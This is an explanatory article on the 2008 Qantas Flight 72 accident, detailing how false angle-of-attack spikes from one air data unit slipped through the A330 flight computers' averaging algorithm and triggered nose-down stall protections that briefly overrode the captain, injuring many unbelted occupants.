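# Qantas Flight 72: how an Airbus A330's stall protection acted on false angle-of-attack data

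## The flight, the injuries and the aircraft systems involved

Qantas Flight 72 was a scheduled passenger flight from Singapore to Perth, Western Australia, operated with an Airbus A330-303. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 ft over the Indian Ocean with 315 people on board when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. The pilots had not commanded this, the autopilot was off and the air was smooth. The computers were applying functions meant to prevent a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. The aircraft was not close to a stall, but one of the three units that supply the computers with air data was sending false angle-of-attack values and marking them as valid.

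The first of the two pitch-downs threw many people who were not wearing seat belts against the cabin ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. The captain diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed there 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The fullest account of the accident is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the government agency that investigated it. The ATSB knew of no other case, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related four-engine A340, in which false data from one such unit had pitched an aircraft down.

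### The course of the flight

The aircraft took off at 0132 UTC (0932 local time in Singapore and Western Australia). By 0201 it had reached 37,000 ft, with the autopilot holding the altitude and the automatic throttle holding Mach 0.82, or 82 per cent of the speed of sound. At 0439 the first officer left the flight deck for a rest break, and the second officer moved into the right-hand seat. Qantas carried a second officer on some long flights to relieve the other two pilots.

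At 0440:26 one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began to send false data. These units compute airspeed, altitude, attitude and position for other aircraft systems. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected automatically and the captain began flying manually. Over the next two minutes caution messages kept appearing, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded in short bursts. The captain's display was fluctuating, but there was no other sign that the aircraft was close to a stall or flying too fast, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The second officer was on the interphone, asking the cabin crew to send the first officer back to the flight deck, when the aircraft pitched nose-down at 0442:27.

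According to the flight data recorder, the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose, had moved abruptly to about 10° in the nose-down direction. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° nose-down. Within about a second the captain pulled back on his sidestick, the hand controller used in place of a control column. The aircraft descended about 150 ft in the 2 seconds before the sidestick took effect, and 690 ft over 23 seconds before it began to climb. The pilots told the ATSB that the movement was very abrupt but smooth, and purely in pitch, unlike turbulence.

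The second pitch-down came at 0445:08, while the pilots were working through fault messages. It was milder than the first, with the nose reaching 3.5° below level and the aircraft losing 400 ft over 15 seconds. As before, the captain pulled back on the sidestick and it had no effect for at least 2 seconds. The pilots could not know whether there would be a third pitch-down, and the first officer, now back on the flight deck, reported injuries in the cabin. They turned towards Learmonth, the nearest airport suitable for an A330.

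| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0132 | Take-off from Singapore |
| 0201 | Start of cruise at 37,000 ft |
| 0440:26 | First false data from ADIRU 1 |
| 0440:28 | Automatic disconnection of the autopilot |
| 0442:27 | First pitch-down: 8.4° nose-down, 690 ft lost |
| 0445:08 | Second pitch-down: 3.5° nose-down, 400 ft lost |
| 0449 | Urgency call (PAN) to air traffic control |
| 0454 | Distress call (MAYDAY), after news of serious injuries |
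| 0532 | Landing at Learmonth |

The ATSB's final report gives a first descent of 690 ft and a landing at 1332 local time. Some accounts of the flight instead give 650 ft and 1350, which come from the interim reports the ATSB issued in 2008 and 2009.

### Injuries and seat belts

The flight data recorder measures vertical acceleration in g, with a reading of 1 g when the aircraft is on the ground. At 0 g, unrestrained people and objects float. Below zero, the aircraft accelerates downward faster than they would fall, so they are thrown toward the ceiling. The first pitch-down reached −0.80 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity, and the ATSB estimated that the rear of the cabin probably went beyond −1.2 g. The lowest reading during the second was +0.20 g, which left people with about a fifth of their normal weight but still on the floor. By then, most of those who had been standing were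 seated with their belts fastened.

The manoeuvre injured more than a third of the people on board but was well within what the airframe could bear. The maintenance manual classes loads between −1.0 g and +2.5 g as normal operation, and the loads recorded on this flight ranged from −0.80 g to +1.56 g. Inspectors at Learmonth found no structural damage, but they found impact marks above 16 seats in the centre section of the cabin and 27 in the rear. In those two sections, 25 of the 50 ceiling panels along the aisles were damaged or displaced.

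At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The passenger figure is a minimum because investigators could not establish whether another 135 passengers were hurt. Eleven passengers and one flight attendant had serious injuries, which Australian regulations define as those that require, or would usually require, admission to hospital within seven days. Another 41 people received hospital treatment without being admitted, according to the ATSB's detailed injury table (its summary puts the figure at 39). Six of those admitted had been on their feet, including four passengers with spinal injuries.

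People's injuries depended largely on whether they were wearing a seatbelt. Investigators obtained reliable information on 164 passengers, of whom 81 were seated with their belts fastened, 60 were seated with them unfastened and 23 were out of their seats. The following comparison of outcomes also includes the crew and a few others.

| Position at the first pitch-down | People | Share injured, where known | Share treated at a hospital |
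|---|---|---|---|
| Seated, belt fastened | 83 | 31% | 7% |
| Seated, belt unfastened | 62 | 93% | 32% |
| Not seated | 31 | 97% | 52% |

These percentages may be too high, because the ATSB made a particular effort to trace passengers who had been to hospital. That probably doesn't explain the gap between the rows, since how people were hurt also differed. Of the 50 injured people who sat without a belt, at least 36 hit the overhead fittings. Injured belted passengers mostly had strains and whiplash, or were hurt by other people and objects landing on them. Only two belted passengers had injuries classed as serious. One was a child admitted to hospital for observation with bruising from the belt, and the other was a passenger with neck pain who had a stroke and entered hospital three days later.

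Many passengers had their seat belts off for ordinary reasons. The plane had been flying for three hours, the meal service had just ended, and the seat-belt sign was off because there had been no turbulence. The crew had asked passengers to keep their belts fastened whenever they were seated, but 12 of the seated passengers who answered the ATSB's questionnaire thought belts were necessary only during take-off and landing or when the sign was on. Eleven of those 12 had theirs unfastened. Others had just come back from the toilet or were about to go. Unfastened belts are a large part of why a command lasting less than 2 seconds injured so many people.

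### Angle of attack and stall

The false value that mattered on Flight 72 was the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the pitch angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. An aircraft sinking with its nose level has a higher AOA than one holding its altitude at the same pitch angle, because the air meets the sinking aircraft from below.

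Increasing a wing's angle of attack (AOA) increases lift up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the airflow over the wing becomes turbulent and lift drops rapidly, which is called an aerodynamic stall. Speed and engine power affect how an aircraft reaches the critical angle, but the angle itself determines whether the wing stalls. A pilot or computer prevents a stall by keeping the AOA below the critical angle, and recovers from one by lowering the nose to reduce the AOA.

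An A330 normally flies at an AOA of between 1° and 10°, and cruises at about 2° to 3°. Just before the first pitch-down, the correct value was a little over 2°, but the recorded values from ADIRU 1 included some of more than 50°. A wing at that angle would be far beyond its stall. The pilots had no direct way to see the error because the A330, like most airliners, does not display AOA on the flight deck. Its pilots judge their margin from the stall by airspeed, attitude and the stall warning. The stall warning depends on AOA values from the three ADIRUs, which is why it kept sounding on this flight.

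### Fly-by-wire control

In a conventional airliner, mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, so its sidestick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move and send electrical signals to the actuators. Among other benefits, this arrangement improves stability, reduces the crew's workload and allowed Airbus to build limits into the controls. The pilot's sidestick movement is only one of the inputs the computers use in their calculation.

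The A330 has a mechanical backup for pitch control. The pilots can turn wheels beside their seats to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface to which the elevators are hinged. But the stabiliser is meant for slow, lasting adjustments and moves at only about 1° per second, while the elevators moved at roughly 15° per second in the first pitch-down.

The A330 has three flight control primary computers (FCPCs), which appear in cockpit messages as PRIM 1, 2 and 3, and two secondary computers with simpler tasks. One FCPC, normally FCPC 1, acts as master. It calculates the orders for every control surface and sends them to the other computers to carry out. FCPC 1 normally drives the elevators as well. If the master develops a fault, another FCPC takes over. The secondary computers can drive the elevators if the first two FCPCs cannot.

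### From the vane to the elevator

The A330 measures AOA with three small vanes on the forward fuselage, one on the left side and two on the right, which swing to line up with the passing air. Each vane sends its signal to its own ADIRU. The ATSB describes the steps from there to the tail as follows.

The vane's sensor produces two independent electrical signals. The ADIRU compares them and continues only if they agree. It corrects the angle for a fixed 25° offset in the vane's measurement, then adjusts it for the position of the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the edges of the wing. It adds a validity flag, which indicates whether the value is fit for use, and transmits the value to all three FCPCs 16 times a second. Each FCPC discards any value flagged as invalid, compares the remaining values across the three ADIRUs, and settles on a single AOA for its own calculations. The master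 FCPC combines that AOA with the sidestick input and other flight data to calculate the required elevator position. The computer in charge of the elevators then signals the hydraulic actuators to move them.

On Flight 72 the AOA value went wrong inside ADIRU 1 after the unit had compared the vane's two signals, so that comparison could not catch the error. An ADIRU has an air data reference (ADR) part, which handles speed, altitude and AOA using sensors on the outside of the aircraft, and an inertial reference (IR) part, which handles attitude, motion and position using instruments within the unit. The two share a central processor. The IR part builds each new value on earlier ones, so its errors persist, whereas the ADR part measures almost everything afresh each time. The ADR part's output on this flight therefore contained spikes, which were brief, large departures from the true value,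 with apparently correct readings in between.

The aircraft's three vanes, three ADIRUs and three FCPCs protect against many faults. If one ADIRU stops working, two remain, and if one disagrees with the others, a comparison can expose it. But switching to another FCPC doesn't correct bad input, because every ADIRU feeds every FCPC and all three computers handle a false value by the same rules. On this flight, FCPC 1 was master during the first pitch-down, and FCPC 2 had taken over by the time the second began. Protection against false AOA data therefore depended on how the computers compared the three AOA values, and a particular pattern of spikes could pass through a gap in that comparison.

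### Control laws and envelope protection

The A330's master FCPC turns inputs into orders using one of three sets of rules, called control laws. In normal law, the computers apply flight-envelope protections, which are automatic functions that keep the aircraft within set limits for AOA, speed, pitch and roll attitude, and load factor (the g-forces on the aircraft). If the system detects certain failures, it switches to alternate law, which keeps some protections in modified form and loses others, including high AOA protection. After further failures, it switches to direct law, which has no protections, and the control surfaces move in proportion to the sidestick and pedals.

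This sequence of control laws is meant to reduce the computers' authority as they lose the means to use it reliably. It works only for failures that the system detects. ADIRU 1 had been sending false data for two minutes when the nose first went down, yet the aircraft was still in normal law with its protections active. It changed to alternate law at 0445:11, about 3 seconds into the second pitch-down.

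High angle-of-attack protection activates when the computed angle of attack exceeds a set threshold. The master flight control primary computer then commands the elevators nose-down until the value comes back down. At high speed, a second function, anti pitch-up compensation, can add to that command. Both functions were active on Flight 72.

There is a sound reason to let such a function override the pilot. A stall in a large aircraft is dangerous, and the natural reaction to a sinking aircraft is to pull back, which raises the AOA and makes the stall worse. If the pilot could override the protection with the sidestick, it would stop working just when the pilot's mistake made it necessary. The pilot is also less able to judge the AOA, having no reading of it, whereas the computers receive three readings many times a second.

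That reasoning assumes that the computers have better information than the pilots. The ATSB stated that a flight control system with full authority over the flightpath has to obtain and use accurate AOA data. On 7 October 2008 the captain, reading the standby instruments and the other pilot's display, had more accurate information about the aircraft's state than the computers did, but his correction had no effect for about 2 seconds in the first pitch-down and for longer in the second. Pilots also misread situations, far more often than once in 28 million flight hours, so one bad outcome does not settle whether pilots or computers should have final authority. It does raise the question of what justifies letting an automatic protection overrule a pilot when its data may be wrong.

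## How the flight computers chose an angle-of-attack value

One argument for letting a protection overrule the pilot is that the flight computers check their data before acting on it. Each FCPC reduced the three ADIRUs' AOA values to a single working value, and only that value could trigger high AOA protection or anti pitch-up compensation. Just before the first pitch-down, the master FCPC arrived at a working value of about 26°, even though ADIRU 2 was sending a correct angle of about 2° and investigators found nothing wrong with ADIRU 3.

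The A330 and A340 were the only Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft that used the AOA processing rules behind this result. On the A330, the FCPCs also treated AOA differently from most of the other data they received.

### Median and average

For most of the quantities that the ADIRUs supply, the FCPCs used the median, the middle of the three values. A single wrong value cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. If two units give airspeeds of 270 and 272 knots and the third gives 400, the median is 272. If the third gives zero, the median is 270. The computer can use the result immediately, without working out which unit is faulty.

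The position of the vanes made the median less suitable for AOA. The AOA 1 vane is on the left side of the fuselage, and the AOA 2 and AOA 3 vanes are close together on the right. In a sideslip, the nose points slightly to one side of the direction of travel, and the air flows differently past the two sides of the aircraft. Both right-hand vanes can then be wrong by a similar amount while the left-hand one stays close to the correct value.

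As a hypothetical example, suppose the true AOA is 4°, the left vane gives 4° and the two right-hand vanes give 7° and 7.2°. The median is 7°, which is 3° too high. The left-hand value would also appear faulty because it is furthest from the median, so a computer that discards outliers could discard the only correct value.

Airbus therefore based the working value on one vane from each side:

working AOA = (AOA 1 + AOA 2) / 2

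In the example, this gives 5.5°, which halves the error. The computer used AOA 3 to check the other two values and as a substitute if it rejected one of them.

An average, however, includes half of any error in either value, no matter how large. If ADIRU 1 sends 50.6° when the true angle is 2.3°, the average is 24° too high, whereas the median hardly changes. Averaging two values is safe only if something else keeps bad values out. The A330 had several safeguards to do this, and the flaw was in how one of them ended.

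### The algorithm step by step

The FCPCs read the three AOA values 25 times a second. The ADIRUs sent new values only 16 times a second, so some readings repeated the previous value. The steps below simplify the process that the ATSB describes.

1. Ignore any AOA value that carries an invalid flag.
2. Find the median of the three values and compare each value with it.
3. If a value stays further from the median than a set threshold for more than 1 second, reject the ADR part of that ADIRU for the rest of the flight. If this removes AOA 1 or AOA 2, use AOA 3 in its place.
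4. In normal operation, set the working value to the average of AOA 1 and AOA 2, but limit how fast it can change.
5. If AOA 1 or AOA 2 moves beyond the threshold, stop using the current values. Keep the last accepted working value for 1.2 seconds, whatever AOA 1 and AOA 2 do in the meantime. This is the memorisation period.
6. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the average of AOA 1 and AOA 2 as they are at that moment. Use it for one sample, without limiting the change and without first comparing the values with the median.
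7. Go back to the rate-limited average. If AOA 1 or AOA 2 makes a new departure beyond the threshold, start a new memorisation period.

A large error in AOA 1 or AOA 2 started two timers at once, one for the 1-second limit for rejecting the unit and one for the 1.2-second memorisation period. If the error continued without a break, the FCPC rejected the unit after 1 second. The memorisation period ended 0.2 seconds later, and the computer could then safely take a new average without the faulty value.

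According to the ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009), the FCPC rejected a unit only if its value differed from the median for more than 1 second continuously. A value that went wrong, recovered and went wrong again could therefore avoid rejection and still be wrong when the memorisation period ended.

The computers waited before rejecting a unit so that a disturbance lasting a fraction of a second would not make them reject it. Rejection applied to the whole ADR part, so the FCPC lost that unit's airspeed and altitude as well as its AOA for the rest of the flight.

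The FCPCs took a new value after 1.2 seconds because AOA can change quickly in a manoeuvre, which soon makes a memorised value unreliable. Airbus had added the memorisation period after a problem on a test flight in 1991. It told the ATSB that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could use a memorised AOA in dynamic manoeuvres. It designed the algorithm so that a second memorisation period could not begin until the computer had obtained a new value. Without that rule, a series of spikes could have left the FCPCs using an old angle for much longer.

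The same concern probably explains why the new value was exempt from the rate limit. If the true angle had changed during the 1.2 seconds, a rate-limited value would have taken more time to catch up. But the computer could still have checked the new value against the median before using it.

### Errors that the algorithm handled

The simplest large error is a step change, in which a value jumps and stays at its new level. If AOA 1 jumps from 2.3° to 20° in steady cruise, and this crosses the threshold, the FCPC immediately uses the memorised value of 2.3°. After 1 second it rejects ADR 1, and after 1.2 seconds it switches to the average of AOA 2 and AOA 3, which is still 2.3°, so the working value doesn't change at any point.

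A step too small to cross the threshold starts neither timer. Half of the error then stays in the working value, so if AOA 1 reads 1° too high, the working value is 0.5° too high. The ATSB describes the effect of such an error as constant but very minor.

In a runaway, AOA 1 drifts steadily away from the true value, but the effect is again minor and this time also brief. Half of the drift enters the working value until AOA 1 reaches the threshold. The FCPC then holds the last accepted value, which contains a small error, while the 1-second count runs. Once it has rejected ADR 1 and the memorisation period has ended, it uses AOA 2 and AOA 3, and the error disappears.

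A single short spike starts a memorisation period but ends too soon for the FCPC to reject the unit. By the end of the 1.2 seconds, AOA 1 is correct again, so the new average is correct. The FCPC has used a slightly old angle for just over a second, which makes almost no difference in steady cruise. Further spikes within the same 1.2 seconds have no effect if they are over before the period ends, because the computer isn't using the current values and doesn't restart the timer. A spike that begins after the period has ended starts a new period.

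The algorithm therefore coped with the ordinary ways in which one sensor or ADIRU might go wrong. It solved the sideslip problem less completely. If both right-hand values differed from a correct left-hand value by more than the threshold for over a second, the FCPC would still reject the left-hand unit under these rules. Averaging reduced the effect of smaller differences, and the memorisation period covered brief larger ones.

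### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

After the accident, Airbus identified a pattern of errors from a single ADIRU that the FCPC could fail to filter out. The first spike had to last less than 1 second, so that the FCPC started a memorisation period but did not reject the ADIRU. AOA 1 then had to return to normal before a second spike began. If the second spike was present when the memorisation period ended, 1.2 seconds after the start of the first spike, the FCPC accepted it as valid data.

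Airbus used an engineering simulator to work out how this could have produced the first pitch-down. Before the first spike the working value was 2.3°, based on the recorded values of AOA 1 and AOA 2. The second spike was 50.6°, so the average when the memorisation period ended was:

(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 = 26.45°

The ATSB gives this as 26°. The table shows the values through the sequence, on the assumption that AOA 3 was also about 2.3°. It omits the change in the true angle once the nose began to drop.

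| Time from the start of the first spike | AOA 1 | AOA 2 | Median of the three | Working value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from the average |
| 0 s: first spike begins | False | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, memorised |
| Before 1.0 s: first spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, memorised |
| Between 0.6 and 1.2 s: second spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, memorised |
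| 1.2 s: memorisation period ends | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 26°, from the unchecked average |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s: second spike continues | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 26°, from the average |
| After 1.6 s: second spike has ended | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The second spike lasted for about 400 milliseconds after the memorisation period ended, long enough for the FCPC to read it about ten times. The rate limit applied to all of those readings except the first, which made the working value jump to 26°. The working value then matched the current average, so there was no further change for the rate limit to slow. According to the ATSB, a spike that was already present when the memorisation period ended did not start another memorisation period.

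When the spike ended, the average of AOA 1 and AOA 2 returned to the correct value at once, but the rate limit, which normally reduced the effect of sudden errors, now slowed the working value's return. The working value stayed high enough to keep the nose-down elevator command active for about 1.8 seconds in all, about 0.4 seconds while the data was false and about 1.4 seconds after it had become correct again.

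The median would have stayed near 2.3° throughout. The flight data recorder stored AOA 1 and AOA 2 but not AOA 3. However, the fault data from ADIRU 3 showed no problem with that unit. If AOA 3 was close to AOA 2, the median was too, whatever ADIRU 1 was sending.

The FCPC was still comparing the three values with their median when it accepted the 26° average. This comparison could lead it to reject ADR 1 after one continuous second of disagreement, but could not stop it from using the bad average before then. The flaw was therefore more specific than the use of an average instead of a median. Airbus kept the average in its revised algorithm but removed the memorisation period, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* page on the redesign.

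A larger false value would have produced a weaker response, because the flight control system switched to alternate law and lost high AOA protection if the working value went above 30°. With AOA 2 at 2.3°, AOA 1 would have had to exceed 57.7° for the average to pass that limit. The spike reached 50.6°, which activated both nose-down functions without triggering the switch to alternate law.

### The evidence for the reconstruction

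The flight recorder could not show this sequence directly because it stored AOA 1 only once a second. It could miss a short spike, and it could not show how long any spike lasted. It did store a value of 50.625° at 0442:26, one second before the first pitch-down.

Airbus estimated the timing by simulating second spikes that continued for different lengths of time after the memorisation period and comparing the resulting elevator movement with the recorded one. The two matched when the spike continued for about 400 milliseconds. The whole spike must have lasted less than 1 second, because a longer one would have caused the FCPC to reject ADR 1 and left a fault message. The second spike therefore cannot have begun earlier than about 0.6 seconds after the first.

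The size of the spike therefore comes from recorded data, but its timing is inferred. The inference is fairly strong for the first pitch-down, because Airbus knew the rules the computers followed, had a recorded spike of the right size at the right time, and had to adjust only one duration to reproduce the elevator movement.

The second pitch-down was harder to reproduce. Airbus varied the size and duration of the spikes, but no single memorisation period produced the recorded elevator movement. The sequence that matched contained at least four spikes in quick succession and two memorisation periods. One of its spikes was 16.9°, although the AOA 1 spikes recorded around that time were all 50.625° and values of 16.9° appeared only later in the flight. The match shows that the same flaw could account for the second pitch-down, but it is weaker evidence that this exact sequence occurred, because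 there were more spikes to adjust.

### Why most spikes did no harm

ADIRU 1 sent false AOA values for most of the remaining flight, but the aircraft pitched down only twice. The ATSB counted 42 AOA spikes on the flight data recorder, although its breakdown by size adds up to 55: 29 of 50.625°, eight of 16.875° and 18 of 5.625°. The true number was probably higher, because the recorder stored few of the transmitted values. According to the ATSB's interim report, the algorithm filtered out the spikes on all but two occasions.

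Most spikes were harmless because of their timing. A spike during normal operation started a memorisation period, which kept the spike out of the working value. A spike that began and ended within a memorisation period had no effect. A spike could cause harm only if it was present when an earlier spike's memorisation period ended.

The recorder data allow a rough estimate of how often that might happen. All 29 of the 50.625° readings came within about 12 minutes, during which the recorder stored some 720 values of AOA 1, so AOA 1 was at that false value about 4 per cent of the time. If the spikes were spread randomly, one would have been present at the end of roughly one memorisation period in 25. The spikes may well have clustered, as the reconstruction of the second pitch-down suggests, so the true figure could be quite different.

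Even so, the estimate helps explain why the flaw could remain hidden for so long. A single spike on a flight could not expose it, nor could two or three widely separated ones. When a unit produced spikes for many minutes, the timing needed to expose the flaw had many chances to occur, but it still might not. The same ADIRU had apparently failed in the same way on a flight in 2006, with false stall warnings over a 30-minute period, and the crew reported no effect on the flight path.

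The size of the spikes also mattered. If the FCPC had accepted a 5.625° spike while the true angle was 2.3°, the working value would have been about 4°, well within the A330's normal range. The recorded spikes of that size began at 0500:32, about 15 minutes after the second pitch-down. By then the aircraft was in alternate law.

### Two sensors wrong in the same way

Airbus had foreseen a different failure, in which two of the three angle-of-attack values were wrong by a similar amount at the same time. The median would then also be wrong, and the correct value would appear to be the faulty one.

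If the true angle is 2.3° but AOA 2 and AOA 3 both jump to 20°, the median becomes 20° and AOA 1 is far from it. The FCPC memorises the last accepted value, rejects ADR 1 after 1 second, and after 1.2 seconds begins using the average of AOA 2 and AOA 3. The working value becomes 20° and stays there for as long as both errors last, because the FCPC has permanently rejected ADR 1, the only unit supplying a correct angle.

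If AOA 1 and AOA 2 are the two that go wrong, the steps suggest the false value gets through even sooner. Both values are close to the false median, so neither starts a memorisation period. Their average starts rising towards 20° immediately, slowed only by the rate limit, while the FCPC waits one second before rejecting ADR 3.

Using the median for the working value would not have prevented either case, because comparing three values cannot identify the correct one when the other two agree on a false one. Airbus accepted this risk because it judged that two air data units, or the parts connected to them, were extremely unlikely to fail together in this way. It believed the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single ADIRU, but on Flight 72 only ADIRU 1 had failed.

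## How the false value moved the elevators and shut out the sidestick

Using an AOA value of 26°, the master FCPC responded as Airbus had designed it to respond to an approaching stall. Two functions, high AOA protection and anti pitch-up compensation, each commanded nose-down elevator, and the computer added the two amounts. While these functions were active, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

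### High AOA protection

The ATSB calls the threshold for high AOA protection alpha max. In a real approach to a stall, the protection works as a feedback loop. The nose drops, which reduces the wing's angle to the air. The vanes measure the smaller angle, and the nose-down command ends.

On Flight 72 the feedback failed because the spike from ADIRU 1 was unrelated to the aircraft's motion. The nose dropped and the true AOA fell, but the working value stayed high. Vertical acceleration fell as low as −0.80 g. A reading below zero means that the air was pushing the aircraft downward, so the wing must have been at a much smaller AOA than in level cruise.

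The protection has to start at a smaller AOA in cruise than at low speed, because a wing stalls at a smaller AOA at high Mach numbers. In *Airbus Alpha protect details*, Machinbird (2010) asked other users of a pilots' forum about the figures for Flight 72. One of them guessed that protection begins at around 4° in cruise, based on a stall-warning threshold of 4.2° at Mach 0.8. This is an informal estimate, but a working value of 26° would have been far above any plausible threshold.

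The function also has a limit on how far it can move the elevators, which varies with the flight conditions. Airbus told the ATSB that the limit was about 4° of elevator movement at the time of both pitch-downs. (It is a coincidence that this is the same number as the estimated AOA threshold.)

### Anti pitch-up compensation

Anti pitch-up compensation deals with a problem that swept wings have at high speed. On a stable aircraft, the wing's lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so when the AOA rises, the extra lift tips the nose back down.

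At high Mach numbers and high AOA, the tips of a swept wing can stall before the rest of it. The tips are the rearmost part of the wing, so when they lose lift, the wing's center of lift moves forward. The aircraft then has less tendency to lower its nose and may pitch up further. To compensate, the A330's control laws can add up to 6° of nose-down elevator.

According to Airbus, the same condition triggered both functions, but they were available in different circumstances.

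| Function | Available in | Minimum speed | Height condition | Landing gear and flaps | Most elevator it could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High AOA protection | Normal law | None | Below 500 ft, the working AOA has to stay over the threshold for 2 seconds first | In any position | About 4° on Flight 72 |
| Anti pitch-up compensation | Normal law and alternate law | Mach 0.65 | None | Both retracted | 6° |

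Flight 72 met all of these conditions when the first pitch-down began. It was at 37,000 ft and about Mach 0.82, in normal law, with its landing gear and flaps retracted. The two functions could therefore together order 10° of nose-down elevator, and the flight data recorder recorded a maximum of 10.3°. The difference is probably unimportant, since the recorder measured the elevators' position rather than the change the computer ordered. At about 15° per second, the elevators took about two-thirds of a second to move that far.

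Airbus used simulations to check that high AOA protection and anti pitch-up compensation had caused the elevator movement. It first fed the recorded elevator positions into its engineering simulator, which reproduced the aircraft's pitching motion without any turbulence. It next tried the pilots' recorded sidestick inputs, which could not explain why the elevators had started to move. It then tested the false AOA values, which reproduced the elevator movement. A further simulation confirmed that 4° of the movement came from the protection and 6° from the compensation.

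Airbus was testing its own design with its own simulator, so it is important to compare the results with the flight recorder data. The design set a limit for each of the two functions, and the sum of those limits closely matches the recorded deflection.

### An average within the accepted range

The ATSB concluded that the 10° command was very close to the largest the two functions could produce. The size of the spike and the averaging both contributed to this.

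The FCPCs stayed in normal law when AOA was between −10° and +30°, a range that included the average of 26° but not the spike of 50.6°. If an FCPC had accepted the spike without averaging it, high AOA protection would therefore have switched off, leaving at most the 6° from anti pitch-up compensation.

Averaging the values halved the error but also hid how implausible the original reading was. Relying on a single vane would have its own risk, because a false value of 20° or 25° would then have passed the range check without any reduction. But a range check after averaging can miss an error that the same check would catch on the individual values. The ATSB listed range checks on the input values among the features that, in hindsight, could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect.

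### Why the sidestick had no effect

The ATSB described the captain's sidestick inputs in both events as moderate and in proportion to the correction needed. The sidestick was working, since the recorder stored its movements, and the elevators had ample travel, up to 30° nose-up. But the sidestick could move the elevators only through the flight control computers, and the two functions took priority over it.

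Airbus told the ATSB that both functions remained active for as long as the working AOA was above the threshold. They stayed active for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down, and during that time the sidestick could not influence the aircraft's pitch.

The command ended about 1.4 seconds after the spike stopped, when the rate-limited working AOA fell back below the threshold. If the threshold was about 4°, the value must have been falling by roughly 16° per second. The two functions then stopped, and the elevators began to follow the sidestick again. The aircraft was still in normal law.

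The flight recorder data roughly agree with this. The captain's sidestick inputs had no immediate effect on the elevators, but within 1 to 2 seconds the elevator positions began to correspond to them. That interval is the delay after the captain's input, while Airbus's 1.8 seconds is how long the functions were active, so the figures need not match exactly.

The loss of control was brief but covered the most violent part of the manoeuvre. The elevators reached their maximum nose-down position about 1 second after the pitch-down began, and the recorder registered −0.80 g about 1 second after that. By the time the captain could raise the nose, many people without seat belts had probably left their seats.

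### The second pitch-down

Airbus's reconstruction of the second pitch-down included at least four spikes and two memorisation periods. In it, the computers gave two nose-down commands very close together, which the ATSB treated as a single event, and the sidestick had no influence on pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

The simulation matched the recorded movement only if the aircraft changed to alternate law at about the time of the fourth spike. This change removed high AOA protection but left anti pitch-up compensation, which also works in alternate law. The elevators could then move up to 6° nose-down, and the recorded maximum was 5.4°. The recorder also showed the change of law in the same second as that maximum, which supports this part of the reconstruction.

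The change of law therefore weakened the second pitch-down but did not end it. As in the first event, the remaining command ended when the working AOA fell below the threshold.

The change does not fully explain why the second pitch-down was milder. That pitch-down began in normal law, when both functions were available, yet the elevators never approached 10°. The first of the two commands may have been too short to move them that far. At 15° per second, a command lasting a third of a second would move the elevators by only about 5°.

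### The computers' internal checks

The aircraft went into alternate law because the FCPCs had detected faults in themselves. Each FCPC had two channels, called command and monitor, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. Both received data from the ADIRUs and performed the same calculations. If their results differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer registered a fault.

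This arrangement could reveal a hardware failure or an error in one channel's software. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which made it less likely that both would contain the same coding mistake. However, the teams worked from the same specification, so both channels followed the same flawed rule at the end of a memorisation period and accepted the false AOA value.

The channels still disagreed because their clocks were not synchronised, an arrangement Airbus had chosen to make the monitoring more robust. They sampled the ADIRU data at slightly different times, so one channel accepted the false value slightly before the other. After the spike, they also began returning gradually to the correct value at different times. Their working values therefore differed throughout the decline, by enough to produce noticeably different calculated elevator positions.

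The computers made two kinds of comparison between the channels:

- **Elevator position.** The monitor channel compared the actual position of the elevators with the position it had calculated. If they differed for too long, the computer stopped driving the elevators and the ECAM, the cockpit display for system faults, showed a "PITCH FAULT".
- **Control orders.** In the master FCPC, the monitor channel also compared its own orders for the control surfaces with those of the command channel. A lasting difference shut down the whole computer, which the ECAM showed as a "PRIM FAULT".

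The elevator comparison needed much less time to confirm a fault, so the computer driving the elevators was the first to register one in each pitch-down.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Master afterwards | Elevators driven by | Control law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0442:27 | First pitch-down begins | FCPC 1 | FCPC 1 | Normal |
| 0442:29 | Pitch fault in FCPC 1 | FCPC 3 | FCPC 2 | Normal |
| 0442:30 | Fault in FCPC 3 | FCPC 2 | FCPC 2 | Normal |
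| 0444:31 | Crew resets FCPC 3 | FCPC 2 | FCPC 2 | Normal |
| 0445:08 | Second pitch-down begins | FCPC 2 | FCPC 2 | Normal |
| 0445:09 | Pitch fault in FCPC 2 | FCPC 3 | Secondary computer 1 | Normal |
| 0445:10 | Fault in FCPC 3 | FCPC 1 | Secondary computer 1 | Alternate |

These times are approximate because the flight recorder stored some of the computers' states only every 4 seconds, and the pitch faults appear only in a maintenance report that gives times to the nearest minute. This may be why another ATSB table puts the change to alternate law at 0445:11.

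FCPC 3 could not drive the elevators, so it could not have a pitch fault. But as master it calculated elevator orders from the same AOA data, and its two channels disagreed for the same reason FCPC 1's had. When it shut down, FCPC 2 became master and continued to drive the elevators.

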